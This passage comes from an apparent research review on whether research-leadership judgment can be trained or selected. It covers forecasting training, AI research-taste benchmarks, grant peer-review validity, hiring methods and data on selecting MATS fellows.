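In the first year, some forecasters took one of two online modules, each about 45 minutes long with comprehension questions. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures and to make sure the probabilities of competing outcomes didn't add up to more than 100 percent. Probability training taught them to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. For example, to predict whether a ceasefire will last six months, a forecaster would first find out how often ceasefires last that long. This module also taught forecasters to average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

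Both modules improved accuracy, and Mellers and colleagues found that probability training helped more. The benefit lasted through tournament seasons of eight to ten months. Over the project's four years, among people who worked alone, those with probability training scored 6 to 12 percent better than those without training. The project provided a new version of the training each year, so these results don't show how long the benefit of a single session would last.

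Forecasters did not differ very much from one another, so an improvement of 6 to 12 percent corresponds to an effect size (d) of roughly 0.3 to 0.6, depending on the year. In the second year, when the gain was largest, the average trained forecaster was more accurate than about 73 percent of untrained ones. That is a very good result for less than an hour of training, although the figures cover only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year.

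Experience helped much less. Forecasters who had already spent a year or more in the tournament, and could see their scores, were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. People who did better on tests of reasoning made more accurate forecasts in every year. These forecasters seem to have gained less from training than others in the first year, and there was no clear difference in later years. This is further evidence against the view that training works only on people with aptitude, but all the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and almost two-thirds had studied beyond it.

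In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that drew on similar past cases were the most accurate. Forecasters may have used this principle mainly on questions that had good comparisons, so the principle itself may explain only part of the accuracy.

### Training compared with teams and with picking the best

The Good Judgment Project also tested teamwork. Team members used a website to share information and criticize one another's reasoning. For the second year, the project took the 60 best forecasters from the first year, called them superforecasters, and put them in five teams of 12. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

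| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, with probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training improved the scores of people working alone by about 8 percent, while teamwork improved the scores of untrained people by about 18 percent. However, all team members learned how to explain their forecasts and criticize constructively, so part of the team effect is a training effect.

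The superforecasters did far better than anyone else. This seems to support selection, although the project also changed several things for them at once. They worked with other excellent forecasters, had a flattering title, and put in much more effort, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Frequent updating is unlikely to explain their whole lead, because they were already well ahead in the first week.

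People with the best scores in one year have usually been lucky as well as good, so their scores should get worse the next year. Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report that the superforecasters' scores did not get worse, two years in a row. Either luck had played little part in the original scores, or working together improved the superforecasters' predictions enough to make up for the luck they lost. The project could have tested which explanation was right by leaving a random half of the best forecasters in ordinary teams.

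Picking the best forecasters also took a year of scored forecasts, in which the average participant answered 48 questions. A candidate for her first leadership post has not chosen 48 projects whose results a hiring committee could review. If PIs make too few research choices to learn from, and the results arrive too slowly, nobody can use those choices to rank PIs either.

### Would better forecasters choose better research?

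Some of a PI's decisions depend directly on forecasts, such as whether a method will work by the summer or whether another laboratory will publish first. A PI deciding whether to spend another year on a method with mixed results could first ask how many of her earlier projects recovered after a year like that. Forecasting training teaches this habit, which would probably make her less overconfident.

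Choosing a problem also requires a judgment of how much success would matter. Suppose one project has a 60 percent chance of success and would be worth 1 unit if it succeeded, while a second has a 20 percent chance and would be worth 5. The second is better, with an expected value of 1.0 compared with 0.6. If the PI thinks its chance is only 15 percent, she will still choose correctly. She will choose wrongly if she thinks success would be worth 2 units instead of 5. Forecasting training might correct her mistake about the probability, but it would do nothing about the more expensive mistake about value. (All these figures are invented.)

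Forecasters also answer questions that somebody else has written, whereas a research leader has to think of the options first. A really new agenda may also have no useful reference class. The training might even make her too cautious. Most unusual ideas fail, so a leader who learns to take base rates seriously might drop the few worth the risk.

Luck is a further problem. In 2011, forecasters had to estimate the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. These scores correspond to probabilities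 of roughly 15 and 19 percent, so the trained teams had probably just responded slightly more to the evidence. Surprises like this mostly cancel out over 199 questions, but over the dozen projects a PI might start in three years, they could easily hide the benefit of better reasoning.

Forecasting training should therefore help PIs more with deciding when to stop a project than with choosing the next one. Within a year, a trial could test whether it helps with stopping decisions. Organizers would give the training to a random half of a group of PIs, then ask the whole group to forecast milestones in their own projects and in one another's.

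### Teaching people to choose problems

Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer at Stanford, and his mentor, the late Christopher Walsh, developed a framework and a course for choosing research problems (Stanford News, *How to pick*, 2024). The Night Science podcast episode *Michael Fischbach and the scientific decision tree* includes some of the lessons: scientists should spend more time choosing a problem before they start work, "date" several ideas without becoming attached to one, and settle early which features of the project are fixed and which can change.

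The framework also covers what happens after a scientist chooses a project. Anthropic's *How to use the Scientific Problem Selection Skill with Claude* describes a version the company built for Claude. It takes a scientist through generating ideas, assessing a project's risk by analyzing its assumptions, choosing a measure of success, and using a decision tree when the project runs into trouble.

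Analyzing assumptions is close to what the forecasters learned. Suppose a project depends on five independent assumptions, each about 80 percent likely to be true. A PI who considers them one at a time may feel fairly safe, but the chance that all five hold is about 33 percent (0.8⁵). Once she calculates this, she might spend two weeks testing the most doubtful assumption before committing a student to the project for two years.

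Like a premortem, a framework can improve one decision without making the person better at the next. A scientist who works through it with Claude each time may choose well only with Claude's help, though that might be enough for a funder. To find out whether the course builds judgment, someone would have to give its students new decisions to make without the prompts. Wieman and Price, in a chapter for the OECD, identify a set of core decisions that frame problem solving in science and engineering, and offer a template for tests in which an examiner can observe particular decisions. Researchers could use such a test to compare people who had taken the course with people on a waiting list, long before their projects had finished.

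Chris Olah's exercises aim at the judgment itself. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he describes the one he thinks is probably most useful:

1. The student writes down a list of problems that might be important to work on.
2. A mentor rates each problem from 1 to 10.
3. Where the student disagrees with a rating, the two discuss it, or the student runs the experiment to find out.

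For example, a student might list a dozen ideas and see her favorite get a 3. The mentor explains that the method needs data nobody can collect. She has learned in five minutes what could have taken her four months to discover, and she can check her other ideas for the same fault.

*Research Taste Exercises* says that a mentor's feedback on an idea is generally worse than the feedback from carrying it out, but aims to provide orders of magnitude more feedback from mentors. Olah's evidence is his own impression that his taste has improved, that exercises like these helped, and that they have helped an occasional person he mentored or managed. He tells readers to treat the advice with some skepticism. His taste might have improved through ordinary research, and he may remember the people the exercises helped better than those they didn't.

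The exercise is also in tension with Olah's own career. He told 80,000 Hours that he tries to work on problems that most of his field undervalues, and that he bet heavily on understanding neural networks when most other people weren't doing so. A student who had learned to match a typical mentor's ratings perfectly would probably have rated that bet low. The experiment in the third step is therefore the most valuable part of the exercise, because it can show the student that the mentor is wrong. It is also the slowest part, so students will be tempted to skip it.

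A small test could show what students learn from the exercise. Before and after three months of it, each student would predict how her mentor and an unfamiliar researcher would rate a new list of problems. If she got better at predicting only her mentor's ratings, she would have learned one person's preferences. If she improved with both, she would have learned something other researchers also recognize, though they could all be mistaken.

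### Using expert agreement as a measure

Any such test needs an answer key. TASTE, the set of AI safety proposals, is an attempt to make one for AI models. Researchers at first agreed about the proposals little more than half the time, and Baig and colleagues looked for the cases in which experienced researchers do agree.

The researchers spent about six minutes on each proposal and scored it from 1 to 5, then discussed the proposals in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if, after the discussion, one researcher reported strong confidence about both and scored them at least two points apart. They also used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, each labeled with the proposal that researcher preferred.

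To check the labels, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not discussed those proposals with the person who supplied the label. These scores agreed with the labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. They also tried a more usual comparison, limited to pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Agreement was 83 percent, but only 50 pairs qualified.

The filtering did not guarantee this result, because the filter used one researcher's confidence and scores, while the agreement came from other people. So experienced researchers do seem to share some standard, at least in clear cases. But Baig and colleagues compared several filters on the same small dataset, which tends to make the chosen filter look better than it is. The result also depends on which pairs they dropped to enforce the limit of ten, and other ways of dropping them gave agreement between 70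 and 82 percent. A PI also has to judge unclear cases, and she least needs help with proposals that confident experts would score two points apart.

Baig and colleagues also analyzed recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers had disagreed.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | Could training help? |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes, with more careful reading |
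| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Only by training whoever writes proposals |
| Unclear how far proposals answer the question | 5% | Yes, with clearer instructions |
| One did not know of earlier work | 9% | Yes, by studying the field |
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalize | 23% | Yes, where experiments can settle the matter |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Unclear, because no experiment shows which weights are right |
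| Other | 19% | Unknown |

The last column is only a rough judgment, but it suggests that a good part of what looks like a difference in taste comes from reading and knowledge, which people can improve.

### What AI models' scores mean for people

The best AI model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance. The researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague first, so their 77 percent is not quite comparable.

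Part of Fable 5's shortfall has little to do with taste. It got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. Baig and colleagues had told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models focused on this anyway when both proposals answered the same one.

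Baig and colleagues also gave models examples of the researchers' preferences. This helped some models but not others, and the models often used shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. A student could easily do the same. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, so a student who practiced on TASTE might mostly learn those two researchers' preferences.

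Research judgment can be scored against citations instead of the opinions of a few judges. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) took 38 papers on training language models to reason and ranked them by how fast they gained citations in their first 15 months. It then gave AI models a description of each paper's core idea, without its results, and asked which of two projects a researcher should pursue. The models of late 2025 were about equally bad at this, even when told that only citations mattered.

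Mahajan, Yilin and yix doubt their own measure, because citation speed may reflect authors' prestige and access to computing power. All the papers were published, so the test can't show whether a model would recognize an idea that will fail. The test also had no human scores for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the models lacked taste or the task was impossible.

Other researchers have trained models. Baig and colleagues list *AI can learn scientific taste* (Tong and colleagues, 2026) among studies that measure taste through citations. A model trained to that standard learns what gets cited. Wen and colleagues (2025) used the results of experiments instead. Results are a sounder standard, but they only show whether an idea worked and can't settle whether it mattered.

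If a trained model can use written descriptions of ideas to predict the results of experiments it has never seen, the descriptions must contain usable clues. That would meet Kahneman and Klein's first condition for skilled intuition, at least for that kind of prediction. It would not show that people can learn the clues, because a model can study far more examples than a person can. If the model failed, that would be only weak evidence that people can't learn to judge ideas, because researchers learn much of what they know by running experiments rather than reading proposals.

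People might need fewer examples than a model does, and testing this would be feasible. At TASTE's pace of six minutes per proposal, a novice could judge 1,000 pairs in about 200 hours, seeing the experimental results after each pair. Organizers would then test her on new pairs from a different part of the field, alongside novices who had spent the same 200 hours reading papers.

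## Tests of whether selectors can identify future research leaders

If judgment is hard to train, an organization can instead select people who already have it, provided its selectors can recognize them. Funding agencies hold the largest body of evidence on whether selectors can do this. Their reviewers score thousands of applications before the research begins, and anyone can later look up what it produced.

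### Do review scores predict citations?

At the NIH, committees of scientists score grant applications, and the agency converts each score into a percentile, with 0 being the best. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared these percentiles with the results of 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with percentiles about 10 points worse earned 15 percent fewer citations and produced 7 percent fewer publications.

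Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year. The gap in citations was about 20 percent before they adjusted for each applicant's publications, career stage and institution, and most of it remained afterward. The reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the applications that they could not have learned from a CV.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the percentile explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. A grant from the more cited half had a better percentile than one from the less cited half only 54 percent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants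 with a perfect score, 17 percent produced no citations.

Both analyses can be right, because one describes averages and the other describes individual grants. In Fang and colleagues' data, a 10-point difference in percentile corresponded to about 96 citations, a third of the 291 that the average grant in Li and Agha's sample received. But citations had a standard deviation of 574, so 96 is easy to miss when comparing two grants. An agency that funds thousands of projects can gain a lot from such a weak predictor, but a fellowship choosing one person to lead a program can't rely on it.

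### How choosing only the best hides validity

Every grant in these analyses had already beaten most competing applications, so the correlations probably understate how well the scores work across all applications. This problem, called range restriction, can be severe.

Suppose a score correlates at 0.4 with later performance among all applicants, and a fellowship admits the top 10 percent. If scores follow a bell curve, those of the people admitted spread only 41 percent as widely as those of all applicants. The correlation among the fellows is then:

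0.4 × 0.41 ÷ √(1 − 0.4² + 0.4² × 0.41²) ≈ 0.18

The score would seem to explain 3 percent of the variation instead of 16. The fellowship would need to follow about 250 fellows to have a four-in-five chance of detecting any relationship, compared with about 47 if it could follow a random sample of applicants. The fellowship might well drop a useful score because the score looked worthless in its own data.

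Fang and colleagues' NIH result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 among the best fifth of applications. Applying the same formula in reverse, and assuming that scores and outcomes follow bell curves, gives a correlation of about 0.19 among all applications. That is still weak, but it explains more than four times as much of the variation. The estimate is rough because a few grants collect enormous numbers of citations and nobody knows what the rejected projects would have produced.

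*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), a review of research on grant competitions, reports that studies have found a weak relationship or none between reviewers' rankings and later success. It also says that some studies of peer review are flawed because they examined only accepted proposals.

### Reviewers who read the same application

Two reviewers who disagree about an application cannot both be predicting its results well. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process and found no agreement among 43 reviewers' ratings of the same set of 25 applications. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on the research it proposed, much as it did with AI safety proposals.

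However, these were all good applications, so range restriction affects estimates of agreement too. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) used real reviews of applications across the full range of quality to show that estimates of agreement from the best applications alone will often be zero, even if reviewers agree reasonably well about the whole pool. Pier and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that reviewers can't rank excellent proposals, but they may still be able to tell an excellent proposal from a poor one.

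Other data fit this explanation. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 percent of the time on whether weaker applications deserved funding, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time on the top ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. Some of this gap would probably appear even if reviewers chose at random. If two reviewers each approved a random fifth of applications, the second would agree, on average, with 80 percent of the first one's rejections but only 20 percent of the approvals.

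Some funders report much better agreement. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, studied 24,897 proposals to a European Union program, each scored by three reviewers. The reviewers' scores typically deviated from the average for each proposal by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. A difference of 5 points can still decide which proposals are funded if most of those near the funding line score within a few points of one another.

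There is no obvious way to make reviewers agree. According to *The Costs of Competition*, training them brings little or no improvement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined whether factors such as reviewers' experience and expertise were associated with agreement in 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, and found mostly small effects. A panel can still average more reviewers' scores, which reduces noise but doesn't remove errors that reviewers share.

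Panels are therefore most useful for removing weak applicants. After that, an organization looking for a research leader usually has to choose among several strong candidates, and these are the candidates reviewers agree about least.

### When funding creates the success it predicted

Grants for young scientists are closer to selecting future leaders, because the panel chooses a person as well as a project. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2015), in *Early career grants, performance, and careers*, followed 260 applicants for such grants in the social sciences for about ten years. On average, the winners did somewhat better research than the rejected applicants as a whole, but no better than the strongest of them, which is a hard standard to meet. Even so, the winners had better careers.

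A grant can improve a career by itself. Suppose a panel chooses at random among equally able applicants, and a grant raises the chance of becoming a professor from 20 to 30 percent (these figures are invented). Ten years later, the panel will seem to have picked the more talented applicants, because a larger share of those it funded will have become professors.

Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Their scores were nearly the same, so a large difference in later outcomes probably came from the grant. The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding* describes an analysis of this kind by Thijs Bol and colleagues. Over the next eight years, applicants who had narrowly lost an early-career award won half as much grant money as those who had narrowly won, partly because the losers applied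 for less.

The advantage may not extend to the research itself. Non and van Honk used the same method in *Getting off to a flying start?* to study a Dutch grant that sends young researchers abroad. They found no significant effect on publications, citations or the chance of leaving academia, although a study of a single program could easily miss a modest effect. If this pattern is general, citations are a fairer test of a panel's foresight than later grants or posts, which depend partly on having won before.

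Li and Agha compared only funded grants, which avoided the effect of the money but restricted the range of scores. Comparing winners with losers restores the range but brings back the effect of the money. A fellowship could avoid both problems by reserving some places for a lottery among all applicants and following the people admitted this way. They would all have had the same program, and their scores would cover the full range. Fang and colleagues have proposed a less drastic lottery, among the best fifth of grant applications.

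### How well hiring methods work

Employers have tested selection for much longer than fellowships have. They usually know the later performance only of the people they hired, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants. This range restriction lowers the correlation between scores and performance, so psychologists adjust it upward. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, found that earlier meta-analyses had adjusted too much. Many of the original studies had tested people already in the job, whose scores had played no part in hiring them, so there was often little restriction to correct. The table compares the revised figures with those from a well-known 1998 review.

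| Method | Validity, 1998 review | Validity, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview, with the same scored questions for everyone | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample, in which candidates do part of the job | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out what the revised figures mean for employers. Critics replied that the adjustments are now too small, especially for mental ability. The practical advice to ask all candidates the same questions and score their answers is less controversial. An organization that relies on informal chats could probably predict candidates' performance much better this way.

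These figures come from ordinary jobs, where researchers usually measure performance by asking a supervisor. A PI has no supervisor who sees most of her decisions. A fellowship could still build a work sample for her job, for example by giving each candidate the records of five half-finished projects and asking which to stop. If the projects were old enough, the examiners would know how some of them turned out and wouldn't have to rely on one another's opinions to judge the answers.

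### An experiment that gave managers random teams

An employer often can't tell whether someone is a good manager or just has a good team. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) separated the manager's skill from the team's in a laboratory experiment with 555 people, mostly students. The researchers first tested everyone alone on numerical, spatial and analytical problems. Then they formed teams of one manager and two workers, who had eight minutes to solve problems of all three kinds.

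A team's score was its lowest score on any one kind of problem, so the manager had to keep moving people to where they were most needed. Her screen showed the team's score but not which kind of problem it came from, so she had to ask.

Each manager led four randomly chosen teams in turn. Weidmann and colleagues predicted each team's score from its members' individual results, subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and averaged the difference over the manager's teams. If four teams were each predicted to score 10 and scored 12, 11, 13 and 12 under the same manager, her contribution would be 2 points. One team might score above its prediction because three people happened to get along, but that is unlikely to happen four times with different workers.

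A manager who was one standard deviation better than average raised her team's score by 0.22 standard deviations (P = 0.03). Workers who were one standard deviation better at the problems raised it by 0.27.

Everyone had also rated how much they wanted to be manager. In about half of the sessions, the people who wanted it most got the job, and in the others a lottery decided. Teams led by the people who wanted the job most scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.09). The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treated all 728 team results as independent, although most managers contributed four of them. The evidence is therefore weaker than Weidmann and colleagues suggest in the published abstract, where they write that people who select themselves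 into management perform worse than randomly assigned managers.

The safer conclusion is that wanting to manage was not a sign of being good at it. The keenest people were also more confident than their results justified, particularly about their social skills, which resembles what Grijalva and colleagues found with narcissists. This is a reason for a fellowship to invite promising people who haven't applied. But wanting to manage strangers for an afternoon is very different from wanting to run a laboratory for twenty years, and someone without much desire to lead research may not last through the bad years.

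Two tests predicted who managed well among the 90 people chosen by lottery. A test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, correlated at 0.22 with a manager's contribution. A test of economic decision-making, which asks people to allocate resources while attending to a lot of numerical information, correlated at 0.23. Personality, age, sex and work experience did not clearly predict who managed well.

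With only 90 managers, the estimated correlation of 0.23 has a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.42. Weidmann and colleagues compared 13 characteristics, so one of them could easily have stood out by chance. But four short sessions give a noisy measure of each manager, so the true relationship could be considerably stronger than 0.23.

A separate study of grocery store managers in South America supports one of the two results. Among 94 managers, those with one standard deviation more economic decision-making skill performed 0.19 standard deviations better, as measured by their stores' sales. Fluid intelligence did not predict performance. The company moved managers between stores for its own reasons, so this evidence is weaker than the laboratory evidence.

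The decision-making test may work because it is partly a work sample, since much of these managers' job was assigning resources to tasks. A PI does something similar when dividing students among projects, so a test like it might help with that part of research leadership, but nobody in the experiment had to decide which problems were worth solving.

### How much selection can gain

Validity alone doesn't determine how much an organization gains from choosing people carefully. It also matters how many applicants it can turn away. If scores and later performance follow bell curves, then:

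expected gain = validity × selection intensity

Selection intensity is how far the average score of the people admitted lies above the average for all applicants, in standard deviations. It is 2.06 when the top 5 percent are admitted and 0.80 when the top half are. At a validity of 0.4, close to Sackett and colleagues' figure for structured interviews, the people admitted will perform better than the average applicant by 0.4 × 2.06 = 0.82 standard deviations when the top 5 percent are admitted, and by 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32 when the top half are.

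The last column of the table adds a training program that improves everyone by 0.5 standard deviations. The 0.5 figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured the effect of training on research-leadership judgment.

| Share admitted | Selection intensity | Gain at validity 0.2 | Gain at validity 0.4 | Gain at validity 0.4 plus training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.32 |
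| 10% | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.82 |

At a validity of 0.4, selection yields more than the training if the organization admits fewer than about a quarter of its applicants. At this validity, a fellowship that trains the top half of its applicants ends up with people as good, on average, as those in a fellowship that admits the top 5 percent and doesn't train them, and it has ten times as many. At a validity of 0.2, which may be more realistic for research leadership, selection yields more than the training only if the organization admits fewer than about one in 60 applicants.

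The gains from selection and training add up fully only if training helps the people selected as much as it would have helped the others. In the garment factories, supervisors who were already good managers gained the least from training, so the combined gain there would have been smaller than the sum of the two. If training works best on people with aptitude, the combined gain will be larger than the sum.

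Selection also changes who gets the post without making anyone better. That is enough for a laboratory with one vacancy but may not be for a field short of leaders. Suppose 200 people apply to a fellowship, and only the 13 or so who are at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average applicant could lead a research group well. If selection has a validity of 0.4, only about two of the ten top-scoring applicants (5 percent) could lead well. Training those ten raises the number to about four.

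If the fellowship admits the top half instead, it will include about 11 of the 13 people who could already lead well. Training all 100 would raise the number who can lead well to about 24, but it would cost far more than training ten, and the fellowship would still have to find out which 24 they were.

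## Applicant and alumni data from the MATS alignment fellowship

MATS selects a small number of promising researchers from a very large applicant pool several times a year. Its 10-week, fully funded fellowships cover AI alignment, security and governance, with mentors from organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood. Each recent cohort has matched about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors.

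A website published in May 2026 analyzes how MATS (2026) selected fellows for cohorts 6.0 to 10.0. It names no author. It very probably comes from inside MATS, though this is unconfirmed. Whoever wrote it had applicants' individual records and mentions that someone called Sanyu spotted a mistake in an application form. MATS lists Sanyu Rajakumar as running its application process.

Cohort 10.0 had 2,203 applicants. An AI model screened the applications and scored those that passed. For empirical research, research skills made up 50 percent of the score, technical ability 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. Applicants who got through could then apply to particular mentors. According to MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, mentors ranked 189 people as acceptable, and 126 received offers.

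The author's conclusions sometimes contradict the tables. For example, the author recommends rejecting roughly the bottom third of applicants who reach the mentors, because mentors "essentially never" rank them. But in the MATS figures, mentors ranked about 32 people from the bottom three tenths, a quarter of everyone they ranked in that sample.

### Which scores predicted mentors' ratings

Mentors rate their fellows during the program, so MATS can check whether strong applicants became strong fellows. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a standardized coding test. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines that test with education, technical background and, from cohort 8.0, reviewers' scores. The table gives the number of people in brackets.

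| Cohort | How often an admitted applicant beat a rejected one on the coding test | Correlation between coding score and mentor's rating | Variation in ratings explained by all measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 71% (499) | −0.11 (57) | 8% (57) |
| 8.0 | 70% (894) | −0.18 (70) | 34% (67) |
| 9.0 | 78% (924) | 0.02 (71) | 26% (55) |

The coding test predicted which applicants got in, but not how well mentors thought the fellows did. The author therefore wants MATS to drop the test or give it less weight. That recommendation goes somewhat beyond the evidence, partly because of range restriction (scores vary less among fellows than among applicants). MATS also had little reason to admit a weak coder unless the rest of the application was strong, just as firms promote weak sellers only when they see some other strength. Coding skill could therefore help applicants in general and still show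 no correlation with mentors' ratings among fellows.

The last column makes the measures look better than they are, because a model with many measures and few people explains some of the variation by chance. If the model used about four measures for cohort 7.0 and eight for the others, the standard correction lowers the figures to about 1, 25 and 14 percent. The last two correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.4, similar to those for structured job interviews. Selection at MATS is noisy, as the author says, but probably no noisier than good hiring elsewhere.

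Predictions of later publications look much worse. The MATS analysis reports that, given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, a model using application data would rank the one who published higher 72 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the cohort. But the analysis tested each model on the same 21 to 87 fellows used to build it. In cohort 9.0, only 13 of 87 fellows had published. An ordinary model built from eight columns of random numbers would typically score about 74 percent on a group like that, and the real one scored 75 percent. These results are therefore almost no evidence that the applications predicted publications.

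MATS also compared its application scores with one external test, a five-hour research engineering test that 87 applicants to cohort 10.0 completed for a group of mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between the two sets of scores, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26. These applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, so the correlation among all applicants would probably be higher.

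### Applicants who came by other routes

Some applicants to MATS cohort 10.0 were advanced to mentors without a high enough overall score. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares how many of them the mentors ranked.

| Route | People | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in empirical research who reached the mentors | 791 | 19% |
| Top 10 percent on the coding test | 14 | 36% |
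| Trained by Neel Nanda, failed the central screen | 14 | 57% |
| Trained by Neel Nanda, passed the central screen | 9 | 56% |
| Recommended by an AI model for a particular mentor | 118 | 11% |

The author concludes that the coding route clearly added value, because mentors ranked 5 of these 14 people and none of the 14 lowest scorers who advanced normally. This comparison is too favorable to the coders, because their overall scores were about average for people who reached the mentors. Compared with everyone at that stage, the coders' result of 5 out of 14 could easily be due to luck.

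Nanda's trainees did equally well whether or not they passed the central screen. He runs his own selection process, so some of these rankings may be his own, and he had already seen the trainees work. He may have selected more accurately than the central screen, or he may have looked for different qualities.

None of this shows how these people performed as fellows. Cohort 10.0 had only just begun, so its mentors had not yet rated anyone.

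### Whether anyone measured taste or independence

Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to its mission, but not separately on research taste or independence. The four ratings also overlap a lot. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 69 percent of the variation in them, which implies that any two typically correlate at about 0.5 to 0.6. A mentor who likes a fellow's code may also rate her knowledge higher.

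Reviewers scored applicants' research independence in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. The score seemed to help predict mentors' ratings, but the evidence is weak because each cohort had fewer than 70 fellows.

For cohort 10.0, many mentors also asked for a test of research taste, in which applicants evaluated an imaginary research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took it. Mentors ranked 47 percent of those who exceeded expectations and 12 percent of those who fell below them. Taste scores barely correlated (0.03) with the overall application score, so the test measured something the rest of the application didn't.

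However, mentors who requested the test presumably looked at the results, so the scores may have predicted the rankings partly by influencing them. Applicants can also cheat on the test. Its graders flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools, and those 24 scored as high on average as the honest applicants in the top category.

In the earlier cohort covered by *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the average scholar reported improving by 1.35 points out of 10 in taste, 1.53 in technical depth and 1.93 in breadth of knowledge. Scholars may well have learned some taste, but people tend to feel they have improved after working hard at something for weeks.

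Mentors of the same cohort thought 77 percent of 56 scholars could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 16 percent, or about nine people, could found a new AI safety research organization. The mentors therefore saw most of the scholars as promising researchers but not yet as founders. MATS could now check how many of those nine went on to found or lead something.

### What alumni say the program did for them

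*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 scholars who stayed on after the main program. Within about five months, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety, and another 22 percent were doing some related work. Three-quarters had published, counting blog posts and code. Of those who published, 57 percent had work accepted by a conference.

A survey in the third quarter of 2025 received responses from 123 alumni, but MATS gives no response rate. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says it has supported 446 researchers, so the rate was probably about 28 percent, or higher if some of them joined after the survey. Successful alumni were probably more likely to respond. The employment figures are also hard to interpret. The figures by cohort imply that about 95 percent of respondents worked for an AI safety organization and about 81 percent for a frontier AI company, but the accompanying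 text puts the share at AI safety organizations at 50 to 80 percent or more.

Respondents also reported how MATS had helped them. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The author concludes that contacts and credentials mattered more than skill, although skill was the most common single answer. That answer doesn't distinguish learning to choose better problems from learning to run experiments faster.

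An earlier survey, with a 46 percent response rate, asked alumni whether they would have produced their publication without MATS. Seventy-eight percent said that it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. These two answers should not be combined, because an alumnus who thinks there was a 20 percent chance that he would never have written his paper without MATS can honestly answer "possibly". Ten percent of alumni said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

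A few alumni have gone on to set research agendas. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. In an announcement from MATS, he says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training, said that something like its agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

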